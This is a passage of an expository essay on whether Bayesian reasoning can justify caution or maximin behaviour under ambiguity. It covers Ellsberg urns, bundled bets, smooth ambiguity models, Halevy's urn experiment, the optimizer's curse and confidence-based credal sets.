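Soares thinks ordinary utilities already provide all the caution a sensible person needs. His example is a choice between a certain $100 and a gamble on a thousand-sided die that costs $898 if it shows a 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but Soares would take the certain $100 because losing $898 is worse than its size in dollars suggests. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the gamble, because they would already include the pain of losing. The example shows that a person can be cautious without Caul's preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences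 are incoherent. Caul can reply that the figures for each world are not his utilities.

The belief in coexisting worlds is harder to defend. Soares allows that someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could reasonably care much more about whether humanity survives in at least one branch than about how many branches it survives in. That person has a physical theory that implies the branches exist, but not knowing a coin's bias is no reason to believe that a different coin exists for every possible bias.

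### Bets that come in bundles

Risk aversion alone can lead a Bayesian to reject each of two bets but accept both together. Soares imagines paying $1,000,000 for a ticket that returns $2,000,001 on heads, with a matching ticket on tails. Most people would refuse either ticket alone but take both, for a certain gain of $1. They would refuse a single ticket just as firmly if they knew the coin was fair, so the refusal has nothing to do with ambiguity. Risk aversion also doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices, as long as there is only one draw.

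In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, Halevy and Feltkamp (2005) show that it matters whether one decision covers several draws. Their example has two kinds of urn, each holding 100 red and black balls. The known urns hold 50 of each colour. The unknown urns all have the same composition, but Alice, the decision-maker, doesn't know what it is. She chooses a kind of urn and a colour, somebody draws one ball from each of two urns of that kind, and Alice receives $100 for each ball of her colour.

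With the known urns, each draw has a separate chance of 1/2. With the unknown urns, let p be the share of balls in Alice's colour. She then wins twice with probability p², once with probability 2p(1 − p) and not at all with probability (1 − p)². If every composition is equally likely, the average of p² is very nearly

∫ p² dp from 0 to 1 = 1/3

The other two averages are also 1/3.

| Total winnings | Known urns | Unknown urns |
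|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Alice expects $100 from either kind of urn, but with the unknown urns she is more likely to win both draws or neither, because both draws depend on the same unknown composition. A risk-averse Bayesian therefore prefers the known urns. If her utility is the square root of her winnings, for example, she values the known urns the same as a certain $73 and the unknown urns the same as a certain $65. A risk-neutral Bayesian is indifferent, and one who likes risk prefers the unknown urns.

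Any symmetric prior gives the same preference as the uniform prior, unless it puts all its weight on an even split, and the compositions of the two unknown urns need only be positively correlated. The effect also appears with more draws. If Alice makes r draws from unknown urns under the uniform prior, every number of wins from 0 to r has probability 1/(r + 1), while the number of wins from known urns clusters around r/2.

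Halevy and Feltkamp (1999), in the working-paper version of *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, apply the argument to Ellsberg's three-colour urn. With two draws, a bet on red wins twice with probability 3/27, once with probability 12/27 and never with probability 12/27. If every split of the sixty black and yellow balls is equally likely, the corresponding probabilities for a bet on black are 4/27, 10/27 and 13/27. The two bets have the same average number of wins, but black has the wider spread, so a risk-averse person prefers red. In the second choice, the same person prefers "black or yellow" because it has the narrower spread.

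Alice's aversion has a limit. Suppose the known urns held only 42 balls of her colour. She would then win nothing with probability 0.336 and $200 with probability 0.176. The unknown urns give each of these outcomes probability 1/3, so they are less likely to pay nothing and more likely to pay $200. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose them, however risk-averse. The premium for known chances is therefore at most 8 percentage points, or $16 in expected winnings. Other symmetric priors can raise this limit, but only to about 21 points. The maximin agent in Hill's example is far more averse, preferring one known winning ball in 100 to the unknown urn.

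Halevy and Feltkamp add that Alice needn't be sure that she faces a bundle. She is indifferent between the urns if there is only one draw and prefers the known ones if there are two, so any positive probability of a second draw is enough to make her choose the known ones. The premium she will pay for them shrinks as that probability does. The claim explains less than it might seem to, because it depends on an exact tie in the single draw. Raiffa's bettors chose an urn with 49 winning balls in 100 over an unknown urn that offered them an even chance. With square-root utility, Alice would do this only if she thought the probability of a second draw was above about 22 per cent.

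She must also be unable to hedge. If she can bet on red in one draw from the unknown urns and on black in the other, her chances of winning $0, $100 and $200 become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. That is less risky than the known urns, so a risk-averse Alice would prefer the unknown ones. Halevy and Feltkamp mention this as a weakness of accounts based on repeated bets. It is less serious where one decision commits a person to the whole bundle. Someone who buys a used car gets the transmission and the engine together, and if a previous owner treated the car badly, both are more likely to fail.

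Bundling also does not make a Bayesian averse to uncertainty in every case. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom requires an agent who is indifferent between two options to like any random mixture of them at least as much. Halevy and Feltkamp prove that a risk-averse Bayesian choosing among bundles prefers the mixture if, in each state where the options differ, one is clearly better than the other. Bets on opposite colours meet this condition because one has the higher chance of winning unless the colours are equally common. The result can fail without this condition. In their example, one option pays 3 or 2 in the first state and 4 or 1 in the second, the other does the reverse, and a risk-averse agent who must take two draws prefers the unmixed options.

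In the coin example, bundling makes no difference as long as utility equals money. It can matter if the agent is risk-averse and accepting the heads bet means making it 100 times with the same coin. With a fair coin, the total gain averages $5 and typically varies by about $5.50. If the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the agent loses $6 on average in the first case and gains $16 on average in the second, with similar variation around each. A moderately risk-averse Bayesian can accept the fair-coin bundle and refuse the other, and would accept a bundle of 100 pairs, which gains $10 for certain. These choices match the maximin pattern, but if the prize were raised, the Bayesian would accept the refused bundle at a smaller prize than the maximin agent would require.

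But an Ellsberg experiment usually involves only one draw. Halevy and Feltkamp explain behavior in this case with "rule rationality", an idea they take from the economists Ronald Heiner and Robert Aumann. People develop simple rules that work well in their usual situations and apply them in unusual ones too. Halevy and Feltkamp compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject low offers even when they will never play again, perhaps because rejecting them builds a useful reputation in repeated dealings. Halevy and Feltkamp grant that applying such a rule to a one-off bet may be a simple error. Their account could explain why people avoid the unknown urn, but it justifies doing so only when they actually face several risks together.

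### The value of a chance

The philosopher Richard Bradley has proposed an account that applies to a single draw, in which people value a chance of getting something good as a good in its own right. Standard expected utility theory requires this value to be proportional to the size of the chance, but Bradley denies that rationality requires it. The value may instead have diminishing returns, so that raising the chance of a prize from 10 to 20 per cent adds more value than raising it from 80 to 90.

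To apply this to the three-colour urn, let v(c) be the value of a chance c of winning $100. The agent has an ordinary prior over the urn's contents and averages v(c) over them. Taking v as the square root and treating every split of the sixty balls as equally likely gives these values:

| Ticket | Chance of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | Anywhere from 0 to 2/3 | 0.544 |
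| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.816 |
| Red or yellow | Anywhere from 1/3 to 1 | 0.808 |

This agent makes Ellsberg's choices even though it has one prior and considers black and yellow equally likely. The earlier proof that no probability distribution fits these choices does not apply, because it assumed that a ticket's value depends only on the overall probability of winning.

The agent is averse to ambiguity but does not follow the maximin rule. Suppose the agent thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and counts an average loss three times as heavily as an average gain. The heads bet scores ½·16 − ½·3·6 = −1, and so does the tails bet, so the agent refuses either bet alone, even when free to choose which, but accepts the two together. If the prize rises to $1.20, each bet has an average gain of 22 cents in the good case and an average loss of 2 cents in the bad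 case, so its score rises to 8 and the agent buys it. A maximin agent still refuses because the bet loses 2 cents on average in the bad case.

A critic may ask why anyone should care about a chance apart from the prize it may lead to. The ticket holder ends up with $100 or nothing, whatever the urn contained. The account must also distinguish the chance, which is a fact about the urn, from the agent's degree of belief. If chances only expressed what the agent knew, the chance of drawing black from an urn with unknown contents would be 1/3.

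### Has the pessimism only moved?

All these agents are Bayesians, but each starts with a belief or a taste that makes it cautious. If Perry thought that nature was friendly, he would take the option with the highest best-case expected utility over the credal set. A Caul who cared only about the luckiest version of himself would do the same. Alice seeks out the unknown urns if she likes risk, and an agent for whom chances have increasing returns prefers them even in a single draw. Bayesian reasoning is equally compatible with caution and its opposite. On this objection, the constructions have only moved the pessimism from the decision rule into the beliefs or the utilities.

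One can reply that moving the pessimism into beliefs and utilities is useful, because reasons can change those but not a minimum built into a formula. An agent who refuses a bet out of suspicion can look for evidence about what the offerer knows, and should bet if the suspicion proves wrong. Soares makes the same point about hostile opponents. A Bayesian plays as defensively as Perry against them, but only while the evidence supports it. Bundling likewise depends on whether the risks are correlated and whether the agent can hedge them.

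The reply is much stronger for some of the constructions than for others. A person with no liking for pessimism can accept that a stranger selling bets may know more than the buyer, or that extra money matters less to the rich, and these premises do justify caution about particular bets. Perry's certainty and Caul's indifference to all but one world have no such independent support, yet only they reproduce maximin expected utility in full. Bradley's diminishing returns fall in between, since other goods show the same pattern but the main evidence that chances do comes from choices like Ellsberg's. If someone may bet on either colour in a single draw and values a chance in proportion to its size, none of the more plausible premises gives them a reason to pay extra for the known urn.

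## Does being unsure of one's own probabilities produce pessimism?

The Bayesians in the previous section needed a special belief or taste to act pessimistically. Doubt about one's own probabilities seems a more natural source of caution. One agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 after watching a coin land thousands of times, and another does so because it has no idea which way the coin is biased. The second agent is less sure of its probability, so perhaps it should be more cautious.

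### Averaging removes the doubt

A Bayesian can describe this doubt with a second-order probability, which is a probability distribution over the distributions that might be right. Suppose the agent thinks that the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The heads bet loses 6 cents on average in the first case and gains 16 cents in the second, so its value is

½·(−6) + ½·16 = +5 cents

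A coin known to be fair gives the same value. For the general case, let μ(P) be the second-order probability of the distribution P. Then

Σ μ(P)·E_P[u(a)] = E_M[u(a)], where M(s) = Σ μ(P)·P(s)

M is the mean of the distributions. The two sides are equal because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the order of summing over distributions and states doesn't matter. With infinitely many distributions, an integral replaces the sum over P. Replacing the distributions with their mean is called reduction. Doubts about the second-order probability don't produce pessimism either, since the agent can average over them.

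*Second-Order Representations* (Evren 2024) points out that under expected utility, any two second-order beliefs with the same mean lead to the same choices. They can lead to different choices once new evidence arrives. If the agent sees the doubtful coin land heads, its probability that the chance is 0.6 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and its probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.52. Seeing a toss of the fair coin doesn't change its probabilities. Suppose the agent may watch one toss and then pick either bet. It expects to gain 7.2 cents with the doubtful coin and 5 cents with the fair one, so it prefers the doubtful one.

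### Doubt about what one ought to believe

An agent can be unsure what its evidence supports, as well as being unsure of the coin's chance of landing heads. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, considers a person who is evenly divided over whether the rational degree of confidence in some claim is 60 or 80 per cent. The natural answer is to be 70 per cent confident. This follows from a principle called Rational Reflection, which requires a person's probability for a claim to equal the expected value of the rational probability. Under this principle, someone evenly divided over whether the rational probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6 assigns it 0.5 and buys the heads bet.

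However, Skipper presents a proof by the philosopher Adam Elga showing that the principle is harder to satisfy than it looks. Let P′ be any probability function that the person thinks might be the rational one. In its conditional form, Rational Reflection requires the person's probability for a claim q, given that P′ is rational, to equal P′(q). Now let q be the claim "P′ is rational". Given that P′ is rational, this claim has probability 1, so P′ must also assign it probability 1. Every candidate therefore assigns probability 1 to its own rationality, so a person who is unsure which function is rational can't have any of the candidates as their own probabilities.

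Skipper concludes that an ideally rational agent has no doubts about whether its probabilities are right, so it would have none to be pessimistic about. Kevin Dorst, whose view Skipper discusses, allows such doubts and instead rejects the principle that a person's confidence should equal the average of what they think it should be. On Dorst's view, confidence may differ from that average in either direction, so this view doesn't support pessimism either. In one of Skipper's examples, a person is 80 per cent confident in a claim and thinks the right figure is probably 80 but possibly 60, so they may be overconfident. If we replace the 60 with 95, they may be underconfident.

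### Bending the averages

A Bayesian who wants doubt to affect the value of a bet has to stop reducing. The best-known way to do so comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. In their model, the agent calculates an option's expected utility under each distribution, applies a function φ to each result, and then averages:

V(a) = Σ μ(P)·φ(E_P[u(a)])

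The function φ always rises, so a higher expected utility is always better. If φ is a straight line, the agent ranks options as if it had reduced the distributions to a single one. If φ is concave, meaning it gets flatter as it rises, a fall in expected utility lowers φ by more than an equal rise would raise it. The agent then dislikes options whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. If φ is convex, the agent likes such options. Richard Bradley's account of the value of a chance has the same form, with his function v in place of φ.

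In the 2003 working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility when it knows the odds, which determines u. Second, it also maximises expected utility when it bets on which distribution is right, for instance on which of several experts is the best informed. These bets determine μ and a second utility function, v. Third, the agent treats any option as a bet of this second kind. If a given distribution is right, the bet pays the sure amount that the option would be worth under that distribution. The function φ turns u into v, and it is concave exactly when the agent is more averse to risk about which distribution is right than to risk with known odds.

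For the coin, let φ(x) = −exp(−αx), where x is in dollars and α measures the curvature. Declining has a value of φ(0) = −1. The heads bet has a value of

−½·exp(0.06α) − ½·exp(−0.16α)

This falls below −1 once α exceeds about 9.7, and the agent then refuses the bet. The tails bet has the same two average results in the opposite order, so the agent refuses it too, even when it can choose which bet to take. It still accepts both bets together, which gain 10 cents whatever the bias. The table lists the sure amount that the agent values as much as the heads bet.

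| Curvature α | Heads bet is worth |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | +5.0 cents |
| 5 | +2.1 cents |
| 9.7 | 0 |
| 20 | −2.6 cents |
| 100 | −5.3 cents |
| 1,000 | −5.9 cents |

The effect of the curvature also depends on the spread of the second-order belief. If the two possible chances are 0.45 and 0.55, the heads bet loses half a cent on average in the worse case, and the agent refuses it only if α exceeds about 139. With no spread, the curvature has no effect.

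### Maximin as the limit

The last rows of the table approach −6 cents, the value that maximin expected utility gives the heads bet. To see why, let m be an option's lowest expected utility among the distributions the agent thinks possible, and let w be the second-order probability of the distribution that gives it. With the exponential φ, the option is worth at least m and at most

m + (1/α)·ln(1/w)

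The second term approaches zero as α grows. In the coin example, w is ½, so the value is within 0.69/α dollars of the worst case. Klibanoff and colleagues note that, in general, maximin expected utility is the limiting case of the smooth model with infinite ambiguity aversion.

In this limit, the second-order probabilities matter only in determining which distributions the agent has not ruled out. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 probability that the coin's chance of heads is 0.4, and is otherwise sure it is 0.6. By reduction the heads bet is worth almost 16 cents, but in the limit it is worth −6 cents. The curvature of φ makes the agent value the bet by the worst distribution it has not ruled out, however unlikely it thinks that distribution is.

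Bariletto and Ho (2024) explain in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an exponential φ can also be rewritten as a search for the worst second-order belief, with a penalty for moving away from the agent's own belief. The penalty vanishes as α grows.

At any finite α, the agent differs from a maximin agent when the stakes are small. A short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the agent is nearly neutral about small bets. With α = 20, it refuses the heads bet but accepts the same bet at two-fifths of the size, whereas a maximin agent refuses the bet at any size.

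### Is the curvature a taste or a requirement?

Klibanoff and colleagues treat φ as part of the agent's tastes, separate from its beliefs. Their three assumptions allow φ to be concave, straight or convex. They call the normative case for violating the Sure-Thing Principle "debatable", though they think many people would, on reflection, find the violation justified. Their derivation uses bets on which distribution is right, which can be hard to observe. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derive the formula from preferences over ordinary options by weakening Savage's conditions. The weaker conditions allow φ to be curved but don't require it.

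The best argument for a concave φ is based on the quality of the agent's information. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a person whose best guess is that a particular expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed. This person thinks the guess is much less well founded than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and wants to be more cautious about it. Bariletto and Ho similarly object that reduction treats an average of partly subjective beliefs the same way as an objectively known distribution.

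This is a reason to treat the two kinds of probability differently, but it doesn't show which deserves more caution. If 20 per cent is a poor guess, the right figure may as easily be higher as lower. Someone with a convex φ also treats the two kinds differently, but prefers the poorly founded one. Risk aversion about money doesn't justify more caution about poorly founded probabilities either, because it is already included in the utilities to which the agent applies φ.

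Klibanoff and colleagues suggest another motive, the agent's worry that it will evaluate the options wrongly because it is unsure of the odds. An agent can reasonably let this worry affect its choices, but it isn't a mistake to lack the worry.

The argument from information quality gives no reason for a curved φ when the second-order probabilities are objective. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the agent will bet on a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads or one with a 0.6 chance. These second-order probabilities are as objective as any lottery's, so by this argument the agent should buy the heads bet. Halevy (2007) makes the same point about the model in *Ellsberg Revisited*, where he sees no behavioural reason for an agent to evaluate objective second-order odds differently from any other known odds.

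### Halevy's four urns

Halevy tested whether people make this distinction. Subjects chose a colour to bet on for each of four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. The first urn held five balls of each colour. The second had an unknown composition. For the third, someone drew a ticket numbered from 0 to 10 to set the number of red balls. For the fourth, a ticket draw determined whether the balls were all red or all black, with equal probability. A person who reduces compound lotteries to a single probability has an even chance of winning with the first, third and fourth urns, and should value them equally.

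Subjects stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They received a randomly drawn offer if it was above that price, and otherwise played the bet, so expected utility maximisers had no reason to misstate their values. The first experiment had 104 subjects, who could win 2 Canadian dollars from each urn, and the second had 38 other subjects, who could win 20.

| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
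|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Of the 142 subjects, 23 gave the same price for all three urns with known odds, and 22 of these also gave that price for the urn with unknown odds. Of the other 119, only 6 gave the unknown urn the same price as the first urn. So 114 subjects were not neutral about ambiguity, and 113 of them also did not give the same price for all three urns with known odds.

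Part of this association comes from 17 subjects who priced every bet at exactly half the prize, which may have been a convenient number. Halevy found that the association remained statistically significant without them. The test also requires exactly equal prices, so someone whose prices varied randomly by a few cents would fail both parts of it. This would make the two failures look more closely connected than they are. Random variation alone wouldn't explain why the first urn had the highest average price in both experiments.

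Halevy also sorted the subjects by the theory that best fitted their prices, assigning some unclear cases to the nearest theory. Expected utility fitted 25 subjects. Another 58 priced the urns as if they applied a concave or convex φ even to known second-order odds, a pattern that bundling can also explain. A theory by the economist Uzi Segal, in which people distort the probabilities at each stage, fitted a further 58. The standard version of maximin expected utility, which requires equal prices for the three urns with known odds, fitted only one.

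According to Evren, several later experiments have also found a robust connection between attitudes to ambiguity and attitudes to compound lotteries, in which one random draw sets the odds of another. He says this supports theories with second-order beliefs only indirectly, because the experiments mostly don't test directly whether people hold such beliefs.

These results weaken the argument from information quality as an explanation of people's behavior. Most people who avoided the unknown urn also put a lower value on at least one urn whose odds they could have calculated. Some may have failed to multiply the probabilities, and others may dislike having their odds set in stages. Neither explanation would show that a person who can do the arithmetic ought to be averse to ambiguity.

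### From a second-order belief to a credal set

The smooth model reaches maximin expected utility only in the limit. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, obtain it without taking φ to an extreme. They start with a second-order belief and a separate ambiguity attitude, and combine the two into a credal set. The agent then ranks options by their worst case over that set. Van Oosten and Wang call the procedure for making the set an ambiguity iron, and it has to meet four conditions:

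- If the agent is certain of one distribution, the set contains only that distribution.
- If the agent is neutral about ambiguity, the set contains only the mean distribution.
- If the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity, the new set contains the old one.
- If the second-order belief becomes more spread out around the same mean, the new set again contains the old one.

In the main example, a number β between 0 and 1 expresses the attitude. The agent considers every reweighting of its second-order belief that multiplies no probability by more than 1/(1 − β). It calculates the mean distribution for each reweighting, and these means form the credal set.

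Suppose the agent thinks that every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely. With β = 0.5, it may at most double any second-order probability. The worst reweighting for the heads bet doubles the weight of the chances below 0.5 and drops the rest, so the mean is 0.45. For any β, the credal set runs from 0.5 − 0.1β to 0.5 + 0.1β, and the heads bet is worth 5 − 11β cents, so the agent refuses it if β is above 5/11. The interval and the value are the same for a Bayesian who suspects, with probability β, that a hostile nature will pick the coin after the bet. If the only possible chances are 0.4 and 0.6, and they are equally likely, the belief is more spread out and the agent refuses the bet if β is above about 0.31.

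The construction makes credal sets less arbitrary because it determines how they change with evidence. Suppose the agent treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a coin. With β = 0.6, its credal set runs from 0.2 to 0.8. After five heads and five tails, the set runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, while the mean stays at 0.5. Van Oosten and Wang prove that, under some continuity conditions, the set shrinks towards a single distribution as the second-order belief concentrates on that distribution.

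However, evidence about the coin does not determine β. Van Oosten and Wang consider only agents who are neutral or averse to ambiguity, but note that the framework could be extended to agents who seek it. An agent who used the same set but ranked options by their best case would be seeking ambiguity. The pessimism comes from choosing a positive β and taking the minimum.

Van Oosten and Wang go beyond the smooth model mainly because some institutions don't evaluate risk by expected utility. Banks use expected shortfall, the average loss in a given share of the worst cases. Under this measure, averaging over a second-order belief can make doubt attractive. In the worst half of cases for the heads bet, an agent with a fair coin always loses 50 cents, so the shortfall is 50 cents. It is the same if the chance of heads is 0.4. If the chance is 0.6, a fifth of the worst half consists of wins, and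 the shortfall is only 28 cents. Averaging over the two biased coins gives 39 cents, so the doubtful coin looks safer than the fair one. Van Oosten and Wang warn that a bank allowed to calculate its required capital this way would have an incentive to adopt a very spread-out second-order belief.

### The optimizer's curse

Doubt about one's estimates does justify a kind of caution when an agent chooses the option that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the value estimate of the chosen option tends to be too high even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the agent can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten such options, the expected disappointment is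 about 1.54.

The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best-looking option is then more often the best one. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the original article's figures for expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two units apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior for the options' true values and combines it with the estimates. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

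(τ²·x + σ²·m) / (τ² + σ²)

This correction moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and it moves unreliable estimates furthest. If the prior is accurate, the corrected estimate of the chosen option is right on average, however many options there were. If the prior is inaccurate, some of the bias remains. For example, if the three options are equally good but the agent expects their true values to vary with a standard deviation of 1, it halves each estimate and still overrates its choice by about 0.42.

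The correction often resembles a worst-case rule because it lowers the estimates that look best. The table compares the two for four options, with a prior mean of 0 and τ = 1. The last column gives a simple pessimistic score, the estimate minus two standard deviations of its error.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Bayesian correction | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2 | +0.6 | −1 |
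| +2 | 1 | +1.0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | −1.0 | −4 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.6 | −7 |

Both methods rank the second option above the first, because the first option's estimate is less reliable. They disagree about the last two. The Bayesian prefers the option estimated at −3, because a low estimate with a large error is weak evidence that the option is bad. The pessimist avoids that option because its estimate is unreliable. In the coin example, if an agent's prior for the chance of heads is centred on 0.5 and its noisy estimate is also 0.5, the agent has nothing to correct and still values the heads bet at +5 cents.

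## Can doubts about one's own reliability justify a worst-case rule?

An agent that expresses its doubt as a second-order probability can average the possible distributions into one, which removes the doubt from its decision. Some philosophers and economists have therefore described doubt without assigning probabilities to it. In their approach, the agent judges how well its information supports each distribution and ignores those with too little support. This leaves it with a set of distributions but no weights for averaging them.

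### Epistemic reliability

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, traces this approach to a 1982 proposal by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In their proposal, each distribution P has an epistemic reliability, ρ(P), which measures how well the agent's information backs it. The agent sets a threshold t, keeps the distributions that reach it, and applies maximin expected utility to them:

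C = {P : ρ(P) ≥ t}

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

Reliabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the agent uses them only to rank the distributions, not to weight utilities. A distribution just above the threshold can affect the decision as much as the best-supported one, while one just below it has no effect.

In the coin example, suppose that a 0.5 chance of heads has a reliability of 1, and that reliability falls linearly to 0 at chances of 0.3 and 0.7. With a reliability threshold of 0.5, the agent considers chances from 0.4 to 0.6 and refuses either bet when it is offered alone. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent considers only chances from 0.46 to 0.54 and buys either bet. The decision changes at a threshold of about 0.77, although the agent's information stays the same.

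### Three tennis matches

Gärdenfors and Sahlin imagine a woman considering bets on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and considers them evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. If pressed, she would give every player a 0.5 probability of winning. A Bayesian would therefore value the same bet equally in all three matches, but many people would rather bet on the first.

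In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares supposes that the better player in the lopsided match would win 99 games out of 100. A bookmaker offers odds of 2:1 on whichever player the bettor likes, so a $1 stake gains $2 if that player wins. The table shows the lowest expected gain from a $1 stake, assuming that the bettor treats every probability of a win from 0 to 1 as possible in the match she knows nothing about.

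| Match | Chances considered for the chosen player | Odds of 1:1 | Odds of 2:1 | Odds of 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | $0 | +$0.50 | +$49.50 |
| Unknown | Anything from 0 to 1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Lopsided | 0.01 or 0.99 | −$0.98 | −$0.97 | +$0.01 |

At 2:1, a maximin agent bets on the even match but refuses to bet on either player alone in the lopsided one, because that player may be the one who loses 99 times in 100. It would, however, bet $1 on each player, because one of them must win and the two bets together gain $1. It accepts a single bet on the lopsided match only when the odds exceed 99:1, and it refuses any single bet on the unknown match, whatever the odds. The Bayesian values every bet as in the first row.

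The rule therefore reproduces the preference for the even match, but it treats the lopsided match strangely. The woman knows that one player is much better than the other, but not which one. A maximin agent who knows only this makes the same bets on the winner as one who thinks that any chance between 0.01 and 0.99 is possible. A bet's expected value changes linearly with the chance, so it is lowest at one end of the interval, and ruling out the middle makes no difference. If the threshold left the chances from 0.01 to 0.99 for the unknown match, the agent would treat it the same way as the lopsided match.

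### A higher standard for higher stakes

Hill gives a more serious example of the intuition behind these rules. A doctor thinks that each of two patients has a 2/3 probability of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support this figure, while the other's contradict each other. It seems reasonable for the doctor to be more cautious about the second patient. A Bayesian doctor could order another test for the second patient, because the result is more likely to change that patient's probability. If no further test were available, however, a Bayesian doctor would have to treat both patients alike.

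A fixed threshold can make an agent cautious about trivial matters. Suppose an agent considers every possible composition of an unfamiliar urn when judging a $1 billion bet on drawing black. With a fixed threshold, it must also consider every composition when judging a $1 bet, so it values both bets at nothing. Gärdenfors and Sahlin have no formal account of how the threshold should depend on the decision. Hill provides one, based on the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence an agent should require in a belief before relying on it.

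Hill's model starts with a confidence ranking, a series of credal sets, each contained in the next. The agent holds a judgement, such as "black has a probability of at least 1/4", with more confidence if all the distributions in a larger set agree on it. Hill compares the sets to groups of scientists. A claim that only the leading experts accept unanimously has less support than one on which the whole profession agrees. Because the ranking depends only on the order of the distributions, an agent can build it from Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliabilities by ignoring the exact numbers.

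Hill adds a cautiousness coefficient, D, which assigns one of the sets to each option and picks larger sets for higher stakes. Combined with maximin expected utility, this gives

V(a) = min over P in D(a) of E_P[u(a)]

For example, an agent might evaluate three sizes of the heads bet like this:

| Price of the bet | Prize on heads | Chances of heads considered | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
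| 50 cents | $1.10 | 0.5 only | +5 cents |
| $50 | $110 | 0.46 to 0.54 | +60 cents |
| $50,000 | $110,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −$6,000 |

The agent buys the first two bets and refuses the third. An agent with diminishing returns to money might do the same, but it would refuse the large bet even if it knew the coin was fair. In Hill's model, the agent can buy a large bet on a coin whose chances it knows.

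Hill shows that an agent can let its prices depend on the stakes without accepting a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them black. A person may refuse to pay more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million on black, but be willing to pay much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. Ordinary credal sets don't allow this, because they require the same price per dollar of prize at every scale. Hill weakens this condition so that the price a buyer will pay per dollar of prize may fall, but not rise, as the stakes grow. Together with the other conditions that characterise credal sets, the weaker condition yields prices based on the lowest probability in a set that depends on the stakes. All such prices avoid a sure loss.

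But the model needs a rule for what counts as a single decision. A hundred thousand 50-cent heads bets on the same toss are equivalent to one $50,000 bet, yet an agent accepts them all if it considers them one at a time and refuses them if it considers them as a package. An agent that uses maximin expected utility with a fixed set doesn't have this problem, since a hundred thousand copies of a bet are worth exactly a hundred thousand times as much as one.

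Hill defends the maxim by arguing that a tool should suit its task, as a large hammer suits work on a wall better than work on a bookcase. This explains why an agent should rely on fewer beliefs when lives or fortunes are at stake, but not why the agent should then choose by the lowest expected utility. An optimist could follow the same maxim and choose by the highest expected utility. This optimist would value the 50-cent bet at 10 cents per dollar staked and the $50,000 bet at 32 cents per dollar, so higher stakes would make the optimist bolder. Hill also states a more specific principle, that an agent should choose boldly with enough confidence and cautiously without it. This principle excludes the optimist because it already includes a preference for caution.

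Hill treats the cautiousness coefficient as a taste. In his example, Ann and Bob have the same confidence ranking for an urn. When $1 billion is at stake, Ann considers every probability of black from 0 to 1, while Bob considers only those from 0.25 to 0.75. They have the same beliefs, but Ann is less willing to rely on beliefs that she holds with limited confidence. In public decisions, experts could provide the ranking and policymakers could choose how cautious to be. Separating belief from caution is the model's main advantage over a plain credal set, which mixes the two. But if the separation is right, two people can agree completely about how unreliable their probabilities are and still disagree about how pessimistic to be.

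### Evidence that supports several states at once

The economists Sujoy Mukerji (1997) and Paolo Ghirardato (2001) considered a different kind of doubt, in which agents know that they only partly understand the situation. Such an agent may have evidence that one of several states will occur but no evidence about which.

The agent represents its evidence with weights that add up to 1, but it gives these weights to sets of states as well as to single states. Let m(E) be the weight that the evidence gives to the set E as a whole, without dividing it among the states inside. An option a is then worth

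V(a) = Σ m(E) · [lowest u(a(s)) among the states s in E]

If every set contains a single state, m is an ordinary probability distribution and V is expected utility. If all the weight is on the set of all states, V is the option's worst outcome, as in plain maximin.

The model suits Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where m(red) = 1/3 and m(black or yellow) = 2/3. If winning has a utility of 1, the ticket on black is worth

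1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 0 = 0

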